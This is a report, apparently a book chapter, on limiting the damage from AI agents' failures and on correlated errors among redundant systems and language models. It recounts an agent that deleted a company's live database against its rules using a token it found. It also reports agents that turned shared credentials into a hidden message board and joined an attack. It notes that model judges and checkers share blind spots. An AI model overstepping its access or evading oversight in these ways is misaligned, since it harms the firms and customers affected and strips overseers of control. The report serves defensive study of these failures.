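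History does not settle whether a global industrial civilisation could recover from collapse, because none has ever collapsed. People have survived the end of states and empires, and others have later built new ones. But those collapses were regional, and the survivors often had neighbours who still had crops, animals and working institutions. Any precise probability of recovery from a global collapse therefore rests mostly on judgement.

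This uncertainty affects what is worth funding. If a collapse would probably be permanent, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that strengthening humanity's ability to survive and rebuild may be particularly important. If even enormous destruction would barely change the chance of eventual extinction, funders would do better to concentrate on dangers that could kill everyone despite such preparations.

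A collapse caused by AI might also be harder to recover from than one caused by war or disease. Survivors of a pandemic can start rebuilding once it ends. AI systems that caused a collapse might still be running afterwards if they could keep their power supply, and they might have reasons to stop anyone from rebuilding. Even if they had shut down, copies of their weights could survive on storage drives, and a later society might find them and run them again.

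## Whether the reach of an AI agent's mistake can be limited

Some of the clearest evidence about limiting the severity of AI failures comes from incidents at single firms, which are far smaller than the collapse of civilisation. When an agent damages a firm's computer systems, people can often find out how far the damage spread, what stopped it and how long repairs took.

An agent's blast radius is everything one mistake or compromise can affect before somebody has to authorise something new. Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that it depends on which passwords and other credentials the agent holds, which files it can change, which computers it can contact over the network, and which tools and services will act on its requests.

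A warning in the agent's instructions doesn't limit what the agent is able to do. An agent told never to delete customer data will probably delete it less often, but if it misunderstands what it is deleting, the storage system will still accept its password and carry out the command.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

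The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential did not match, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, roughly a virtual hard disk. It looked for a token, a kind of password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. With a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, it then deleted the volume with the live database in nine seconds.

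According to Crane, the agent's rules prohibited it from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When he questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour may not be accurate, but the rules did not prevent the deletion.

Crane says he created the token to manage web domains, did not know it could delete data, and could not have chosen a narrower one because Railway had none. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens did exist, each limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works but not what it can do there,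 so even one limited to PocketOS's live environment might have been able to delete the live database.

Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so Crane believed they had been deleted too. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Thirty hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

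*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane's announcement on Sunday that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, and the chief executive confirmed this. Railway also keeps backups at another site in case of fires and hardware failures, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back. Crane's first post, which millions of people saw, came before the recovery. Jarmak's book describes what appears to be the same incident but treats the backups as lost.

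PocketOS had arranged its data the way Brackwell did, the invented firm that closed after an agent wiped its database and backup together. PocketOS was able to recover, as Aldmoor was, because a copy survived the agent's command. The lasting damage was about two days of disruption, much of it because Crane did not know that a full copy existed.

A week after the deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions requested by a program would now wait 48 hours before becoming final, as deletions made through its website already did. An agent can still make the same mistake just as often, but its owner has two days to notice and undo it.

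### Keeping the recovery path out of reach

Jarmak concludes from such cases that no credential an agent can get hold of should allow it to delete, rewrite or replace a backup, or shorten how long the firm keeps it. If the agent needs to check whether last night's backup worked, it can read a status page that gives it no control over the backups.

This rule is hard to follow because an agent may have indirect routes to the same backup. It might find an administrator's stored token, just as PocketOS's agent found a stored token for web domains. It could also give itself a more powerful role, edit the policy that sets permissions, or use another program with wider permissions to do the job. A firm that lists only the tools it meant the agent to use will miss these routes.

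Jarmak therefore recommends testing the boundary in both directions. Staff use the agent's ordinary access to attempt the forbidden action and check that the system refuses it. They also use the temporary permission meant for a particular repair to check that the repair works and that neighbouring destructive actions still fail. They have to repeat these tests whenever a role or tool changes, because a pass applies only to the setup they tested. Even a backup that the agent cannot reach may fail along with the original from some other shared cause.

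### Limits inside limits

Protecting the backups does not stop an agent from damaging everything else. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes five nested limits, from the program itself out to the money it can spend. PocketOS shows why a firm may need several of them.

| Limit | What it restricts | Would it have stopped the PocketOS deletion? |
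|---|---|---|
| Process | Which other programs on the computer the agent can affect | Not alone, because the data was on Railway's computers |
| Files | Which files the agent can read or change | Probably, if it had hidden the file containing the token |
| Network | Which other computers the agent can contact | Yes, if it had blocked Railway, but the agent may have needed Railway for its work |
| Rate of action | How many actions the agent can take per minute | No, because the deletion took one command |
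| Budget | How much the agent can spend or use in total | No, because deleting data uses almost none of a budget |

The last two limits are more useful against a mistake that an agent keeps repeating. Suppose Aldmoor's agent starts giving £20 refunds to customers who are owed nothing, at 100 a minute, and the staff take half an hour to notice. With no limits, Aldmoor would lose £60,000. A limit of two refunds a minute would reduce the loss to £1,200. A total refund budget would cap it at £500 if set to that amount, even if nobody noticed for a week.

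Within these limits, Jarmak would let an agent read by default and make it request each kind of change separately. An agent investigating a failed software update, for example, could read the logs and settings but not alter anything. If it concluded that the firm should restore the previous version, it would ask for permission to do so on one named service, and the permission would expire after use.

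These measures make sense, and a firm can check whether its own limits hold. It is much less clear how much damage the measures prevent in practice. Jarmak found incident reports and accounts from individual organisations, but no controlled comparison of the containment practices the book recommends.

### Amazon's outages

An agent often has too much reach because it has the same permissions as the person using it. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption to one system in December 2025, after engineers let its AI coding tool Kiro make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

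Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. In both accounts someone's access was too wide, so the two sides disagree more about blame than about how the failure happened. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems.

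They also disagree about a second outage. The Financial Times quoted Amazon as saying that user error was responsible "in both instances", but Amazon later called the claim that another event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". The two statements may be consistent, because Amazon had also told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect any service its cloud customers use.

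The December failure did not spread far. Amazon says it affected one service, for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. The Financial Times agreed that it was much less severe than a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that took ChatGPT and many other services offline. Dividing the cloud into separate regions and services may have helped contain the damage, though neither account shows this.

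In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. According to the note, senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level staff.

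Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that AI-written code caused none of them, and that it had introduced no new approval rule. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The newspaper reported that someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The public evidence does not establish how much AI contributed.

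Amazon says that in the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that its systems let the error have a "broader impact than it should have". The engineer already had permission to make the change, so restricting the tool's credentials would have made no difference. To contain this kind of error, a firm has to limit how much any one change can affect, whoever makes it.

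A few well-publicised incidents are weak evidence of how often agents do lasting damage. Jarmak cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions. In 90.5% of the episodes where an agent departed from what its user wanted, it wasted effort and reduced trust but caused no irreversible harm. In 91% of the visibly resolved episodes, the user had to correct the agent explicitly. The study covers only people who chose to share their sessions and omits failures that nobody noticed, so the true share of harmful episodes could be higher or lower.

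### Testing a repair before running it

Companies also use AI to repair failures, and a bad repair can do more damage than the original fault. Online services often consist of dozens of small programs that depend on one another, so restarting one of them can disrupt several others. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system called GuardedAct that tries each proposed repair on a simulated copy of the service first. It then gives the repair a score:

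score = 1 − (B/Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the repair's estimated reach. To calculate it, GuardedAct takes the programs within three links of the one under repair and measures how much of the simulation each spends running badly, giving more weight to busier programs. Bmax is the largest reach among the repairs proposed for that incident. The last term, r, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily people can reverse that type of repair. Cai and colleagues set it using 30 past recoveries they labelled by hand.

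GuardedAct automatically runs repairs that score at least 0.6 and sends the rest to a person. A configuration rollback, which restores earlier settings, has an r of 0.9. Even if it has the largest reach of all the options, it scores 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9 and runs automatically. A restart has an r of only 0.1. If its reach is half the maximum, it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and goes to a person.

A weakness of the formula is that it compares repairs only with one another. A configuration rollback never scores below 0.9, so it always runs without review, however much of the service it disrupts. If a restart is the only option, B equals Bmax and the score is 0.1, even when the simulation predicts very little disruption.

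Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network with 30 running components. They introduced five kinds of fault, including a memory leak and an invalid setting, and ran 100 trials of each. They compared GuardedAct with a fixed rulebook and with two simpler uses of the same AI model. The model was about as capable as GPT-4, which is well behind today's best.

| Method | Service recovered within five minutes | Healthy parts of the service that the repair damaged | Repairs sent to a person |
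|---|---|---|---|
| AI model acts directly | 64% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rulebook | 66% | 19.8% | 0% |
| AI model chooses from five types of repair | 78% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

Restricting the model to five types of repair nearly halved the damage, and GuardedAct cut the remaining damage by almost two-thirds. Some of that second improvement may come from the people who reviewed 35% of GuardedAct's repairs, since nobody reviewed the other methods' repairs. The simulation added about eight seconds to each repair.

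GuardedAct also relies on a correct diagnosis of the fault and a complete map of how the programs depend on one another. It can run a repair that looks harmless in the simulation but targets the wrong program. Cai and colleagues tested it on only one application, so its results may not carry over to larger and messier systems.

### Stopping bad data that has already spread

GuardedAct checks an action before it happens. When several agents work together, though, one agent's error may spread to the others before anyone notices it. Switching off only the first agent then leaves the rest acting on bad data, while stopping all of them discards good work.

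*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid both problems. The system records which agent read which data. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock traces these records forward to find every agent that used that output, directly or through another agent. It can then quarantine all of those agents or make a selective cut, which removes only the permissions through which the bad data could cause a protected action, such as a command to a device.

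The selective cut works only if the order to block an action arrives before the action happens. Airlock therefore relies only on blocks predicted to take effect in time. It also holds back more than necessary at first, and releases the extra holds once it has confirmed that the bad data has no remaining route to a protected action.

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the built-in controls of two common systems for running groups of agents, Google's A2A and LangGraph. They planted faulty data and set off the alert themselves.

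| Control | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Typical share of healthy work kept without redoing it |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the whole run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to a saved state and run again | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: selective cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

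The difference between Airlock's two methods was not statistically significant in these runs. It was much larger when the fault spread as widely as possible. In that case, quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the selective cut kept all of it.

The researchers also ran 161 trials in real rooms, where agents used a shared calendar to set lamps and post announcements. Some trials used recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. After the researchers corrupted a booking and raised the alert, agents without Airlock took 135 wrong actions, and agents with it took none. When the error began with the main planning agent, quarantine stopped an assistant from answering questions about the schedule. With the selective cut, the assistant answered five of six correctly.

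These results depend on someone or something raising the alert, and Airlock cannot reverse actions taken before the alert. Airlock also failed to keep up when Zhan and colleagues spread 63 agents across 63 simulated sites. Its records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and harmful actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs, though Airlock did not wrongly report in those runs that it had contained the problem.

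Everything so far concerns mistakes and faults, not a highly capable adversary that would search for the indirect routes Jarmak describes. Zhan and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that adapt to evade Airlock.

Zhan and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026 that came closer to this. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with agents it meant to keep apart, but the agents used their legitimate credentials to turn a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI stopped the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Limiting each agent's permissions was not enough, because the agents could combine what each was allowed to do.

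### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state, so it can repair a deleted table or a bad setting, but it cannot retrieve anything that has left the system. If Aldmoor's agent emails the customer list to a stranger, restoring the database will not undo the disclosure. Read-only access does not prevent this, since an agent can disclose whatever it can read.

A firm can refund a payment or apologise for a message, but the customer may already have missed the rent or acted on false information. When Crane restored the three-month-old backup, PocketOS's newest customers disappeared from its database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. He expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. The restoration also removed three months of correct bookings, because restoring an old state loses good changes as well as bad ones.

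Running a task again after a rollback can also repeat its effects. In Zhan and colleagues' test, returning to a saved state caused LangGraph to rerun 111 tasks and repeat 25 actions in the outside world. Jarmak describes how this can happen after an ordinary crash. A program sends a request but crashes before recording it. Its replacement finds no record and sends the request again, which could mean paying a supplier twice. A firm can guard against this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank recognises the second request as a copy of the first. If the bank does not support such numbers, the program should stop and let someone check.

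An agent's mistake may also persist in the memory of other agents. In one of the Airlock tests, an assistant read a corrupted schedule and carried the error into every later conversation. When the alert came late, the selective cut could stop the assistant from sending wrong commands to a lamp and keep it answering questions, but none of its answers was correct because Airlock doesn't remove bad data from an agent's memory.

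*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) considers this problem for agents that learn from experience by saving notes, skills and procedures. A false belief may start in one agent's notes, become part of a procedure and then pass to other agents that use it. Deleting the original note would leave the later versions in place. The survey, which draws on 683 papers, finds plenty of work on blocking harmful data when it enters or when an agent tries to act on it. It finds little evidence about repairing what agents have already derived from that data, or about whether the problem returns once they resume learning.

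### What tight limits cost

If rollback cannot undo some actions, one response is to let agents do less. Huang and Zhou point out that every tighter limit also makes an agent less able to do its job, and they advise looking for the tightest limits that still let it finish the task.

When Cai and colleagues raised GuardedAct's threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to below 2%, but the recovery rate fell from 94% to 65% and the share of repairs that went to a person rose from 5% to 80%. Delaying a repair for approval can also do harm when a service is already failing. They recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.7. Loosening the gate by lowering the threshold improved recovery, but removing the gate altogether lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. The paper does not explain this discrepancy.

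Sending more decisions to people also makes each review less careful, because a reviewer who sees dozens of nearly identical requests a day may start approving them by reflex. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers to approve a whole plan, such as a fixed series of steps on one service, while keeping separate approvals for deletions and changes to credentials.

Limiting what an agent can see may itself cause mistakes. Jarmak cites an organisation's account of using agents internally for a year. Small mistakes had large consequences when permissions were too broad, but agents made decisions without important information when permissions were too narrow. An agent that cannot see which database is live, for instance, may be more likely to delete the wrong one. The account covers only one organisation and gives no error rates.

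Jarmak proposes letting agents read many files but change few. That works well for preventing deletions, but every extra file an agent can read is another it could leak. A hospital might reasonably deny an agent access to patients' records, even if the agent makes more mistakes without them. A sandbox that limits the damage also makes it easier to let an agent work unsupervised, so firms have to decide how much supervision to keep.

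## Whether backups and duplicate systems fail together

PocketOS recovered because the agent could not reach one backup, but even well-separated backups can fail together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason. Even a few such failures can remove most of the benefit of redundancy.

Suppose a hospital has three systems that can each do the same job, and each is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are down at once is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

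Now suppose that 10% of each system's failures come from a cause that all three share, such as the failure of a common power supply. In the beta-factor model, this fraction is β (beta), so β is 0.1.

1. A tenth of each system's 1% downtime, or 0.1%, comes from the shared cause. All three systems are down together for that 0.1% of the time.
2. The other 0.9% comes from separate causes. The chance that these put all three systems out of action at once is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.0000007.
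3. The total is 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand.

For n systems that each fail with probability p, the general formula is

P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]^n

The hospital is therefore about 1,000 times more likely to lose all three systems than it would be if they were independent. The third system also adds very little protection, lowering the chance of a total loss from about 0.108% to 0.100%. No number of extra systems could push that chance below 0.1%, but halving β would halve this minimum.

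PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes that the model assumes a shared cause disables every system in the group. When a shared cause disables only a few, as some do, the formula is too pessimistic. β is also hard to know in advance. The nuclear industry has done much of the work on estimating it, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline to a 1975 reactor safety study.

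The same limit applies to the ever-growing set of copies that Sandberg and Armstrong described. If some event has a constant 0.1% chance each year of destroying every copy, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is at most 37%, however many copies there are.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams each wrote their own version of a program, the versions would fail independently. Computers would run all the versions and take a majority vote, so that a mistake in one would not affect the result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs do fail independently.

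Students at two American universities, each working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases. Twenty-three of the programs gave the right results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, while independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

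The programmers made the same mistakes independently, because some parts of a problem are hard for nearly everyone. The common faults Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

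Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

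Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But about two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures, so the rest must have averaged about 415, slightly more than a single program. The benefit of voting therefore depended on which three programs were grouped together. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had to read.

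Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered a wider range of tasks, testing 12 models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or instructions, so asking one model to write the same program in Python and then in Java gives little protection.

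Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot certify a set of systems as independent where failures have to be extremely rare. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the systems fail together less than once in a million runs requires about three million runs without a joint failure.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

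AI models trained by different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

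Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are ones other good models also make.

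Some of these shared errors may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error. This is unlikely to explain all of them, because models also share errors when the answers come from other sources. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), for instance, compared forecasts of real events by three models from different companies and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

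Taking a vote among many models helps less than you might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were often outvoted because the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

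Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on this for nine models from seven families, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ (phi), they are worth

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / 4.13), and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the counted errors are disagreements with human taste rather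 than factual mistakes.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together, which is usually the number that matters for a backup system. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the best available in June 2026. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, so the true size of the gap is uncertain, but pairwise correlations alone cannot determine how often all the models fail at once.

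### Using one model to check or replace another

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check the work of another, because people are slow and expensive. The check fails silently when both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often this happens. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, then

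P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Some made-up error rates show how this works.

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. They found a correlation of 0.36 between two models from the same family and 0.26 between two from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a checker from another company is still reasonable, but choosing a more accurate one is likely to help more.

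Gorbett and colleagues also describe an easy way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks each of two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both questions must have made a mistake, and if both models do this, they share the mistake. The check misses shared errors that are consistent, such as when both models answer that 61 is larger and not smaller.

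Shared errors also distort the scores that models give each other. A model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overrate models weaker than themselves. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models resembling them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

A second AI model kept to replace the first, rather than to check it, is a much better backup against an outage than against an error. Suppose Aldmoor, the booking firm, keeps an account with a second AI provider. If the first provider goes offline for an afternoon, the second model can take the bookings, and it hardly matters that the two would misread many of the same addresses. But if Aldmoor drops the first model because it keeps misreading addresses, the second may misread them too.

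Shared errors can also deprive people of the second chances they get from dealing with many organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got an interview somewhere. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some may have been unsuitable, but if one model undervalued a good applicant, the others were likely to do the same.

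### Where single points of failure come from

A single point of failure usually arises unintentionally, because separate teams or companies each sensibly choose the same supplier.

| Shared part | How organisations come to share it | What can fail together |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Several products run on one company's model | All those products, if the provider goes offline or releases a faulty version |
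| Cloud region | Two AI providers rent computers in the same place | The main model and its replacement |
| Identity system | Staff and agents sign in to everything through one service | The system that broke and the tools for repairing it |
| Software component | Rival products contain the same free code | Every product with the same flaw |
| Update channel | A supplier sends each update to all its customers at once | All the customers, before any of them can warn the others |

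A customer often cannot see these links. Aldmoor knows which two AI providers it pays, but it may not know whose data centres those providers rent.

The small number of leading AI companies makes the problem worse. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that would bring federal help with security. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group warned that a single attack on the systems behind AI could spread across several industries. This warning is a forecast, and the best evidence of how widely a problem in one shared part can spread comes from three incidents that were not AI failures.

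In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The computers shared an update channel and a program that ran so deep inside Windows that a fault in it crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. This was under 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks depended on them, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A spare Windows computer was no help if it also ran Falcon. Customers could choose to stay on an older version of Falcon, but that setting did not cover this type of file.

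CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many of the computers were crashing each time they started, so they could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Restoring 99% of them took about ten days. CrowdStrike has since released such files in stages. If it had sent this file to 1% of those computers first and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed.

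In October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, lost much of its Northern Virginia region for about 15 hours. By Amazon's account, the failure began in a redundant system. Three independent copies of a program maintained the list of internet addresses for a database service called DynamoDB. One copy was running slowly and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the old list, which was now in use. Other systems could no longer find the database, and the many Amazon services that relied on it began to fail too.

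Snapchat, Signal and Lloyds Bank were among the services that went down. Amazon's engineers restored the addresses by hand within three hours, but the other services took most of the day to recover. Amazon's other regions largely kept running, so customers with a working copy elsewhere could switch to it. But some worldwide functions, including changes to access permissions, depended on Northern Virginia. Amazon turned off the faulty automation everywhere until it could fix it.

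An estimated 70% of websites share a software component, the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after using AI models to examine the code. Word of the flaws leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites for fear that attackers would act first. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers but no mass exploitation. The known damage was small despite the wide exposure, partly because one set of fixes could protect everyone who installed it.

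AI caused none of the three incidents, though it did find the flaws in the PHP case. The incidents matter here because AI systems run on the same clouds, contain shared code and receive updates from a central supplier. An AI provider that changes its model for all its customers overnight is using the same kind of channel as CrowdStrike. But a crashed computer is obvious within minutes, while a model that has become slightly worse at spotting fraud might go unnoticed for months. A staged release would catch that problem only if somebody were measuring how well the model spots fraud.

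### Rules for shared suppliers in finance

Banks rely on a handful of cloud companies, and financial regulators have done more than most to address this dependence. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, consider whether they depend too heavily on any of them, and have plans for leaving any supplier that supports an important function. European regulators can also designate a supplier as critical and then inspect it directly. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, though the big cloud companies also sell access to AI models.

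Britain has had similar rules since January 2025 for suppliers that the Treasury designates. These suppliers must map what their services depend on, report serious incidents and test how they would cope with a disruption.

Neither set of rules forces a bank to use two suppliers. Closer supervision of Amazon may make its failures rarer or shorter, but the next failure will still affect a thousand banks at once if they all rely on it. The exit plans do more to reduce this shared risk, provided the banks rehearse them. A plan to move to another cloud over six months can help a bank in a dispute about prices, but it is too slow to help during an outage.

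### Infrastructure that runs on AI

Operators of American critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, are adopting AI faster than they are learning to guard against its failures, according to Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026). Their paper, *Load-Bearing*, is a resilience agenda published in December 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They compare today's adoption of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

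AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, but it also needs data centres, which depend on electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator relied on AI to restart the grid after a blackout, and the blackout had also cut off the AI, neither the grid nor the AI could restart without the other. Generators at the data centre would help until their fuel ran out.

They propose applying what engineers already know about introducing risky technology into critical systems, and doing so now. As AI replaces workers, they expect people to have fewer chances to intervene during a failure or reverse course afterwards. Once operators have rebuilt their systems around AI, adding safeguards could become very difficult and expensive. They think the current rush of investment is large enough to pay for resilience as well, but that this opportunity will not last long. They address their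 proposals to federal and state governments and to companies.

The obvious backup for an AI system that runs a power station is a person who can run it by hand. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* calls for AI to supplement traditional controls, with manual overrides, independent monitoring and clear fallback procedures. Utility Dive reports that guidance from American security agencies and six allied countries also includes operational fail-safes as one of four principles for using AI in industrial control systems.

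But the beta-factor model applies to people too. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* describes how AI could turn from an adviser into the default operator of an industrial plant. The AI would choose the settings and filter the alarms, and the staff would get used to seeing the plant as the AI presents it. An operator who learns about a fault only through the AI is not independent of the AI, because a mistake in its picture of the plant would mislead the operator too. Operators may also practise manual control less and lose the skill, as Aldmoor's staff could with restoring a database.

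This concern is mostly a forecast, and according to the essay, safety rules still treat emergency shutdown systems as a separate last line of defence. Operators could test it fairly cheaply. For example, a water company could run one treatment works without AI for a day each month, using instruments whose readings do not pass through the AI, and would soon find out whether its staff can run the works themselves. The exercise is easy to cancel because the company would lose some efficiency that day.

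### What variety costs

Using different systems in different places limits how many places can fail together, but it may also mean more failures. Suppose 100 hospitals all use the best patient-record system, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that takes it down everywhere. If they instead split among ten systems, each system has fewer customers to pay for testing, so its yearly chance of such a fault is 2%.

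| | One system | Ten independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals that lose their records each year | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of some failure in a given year | 1% | 18% |
| Hospitals affected by a single fault | 100 | 10 |
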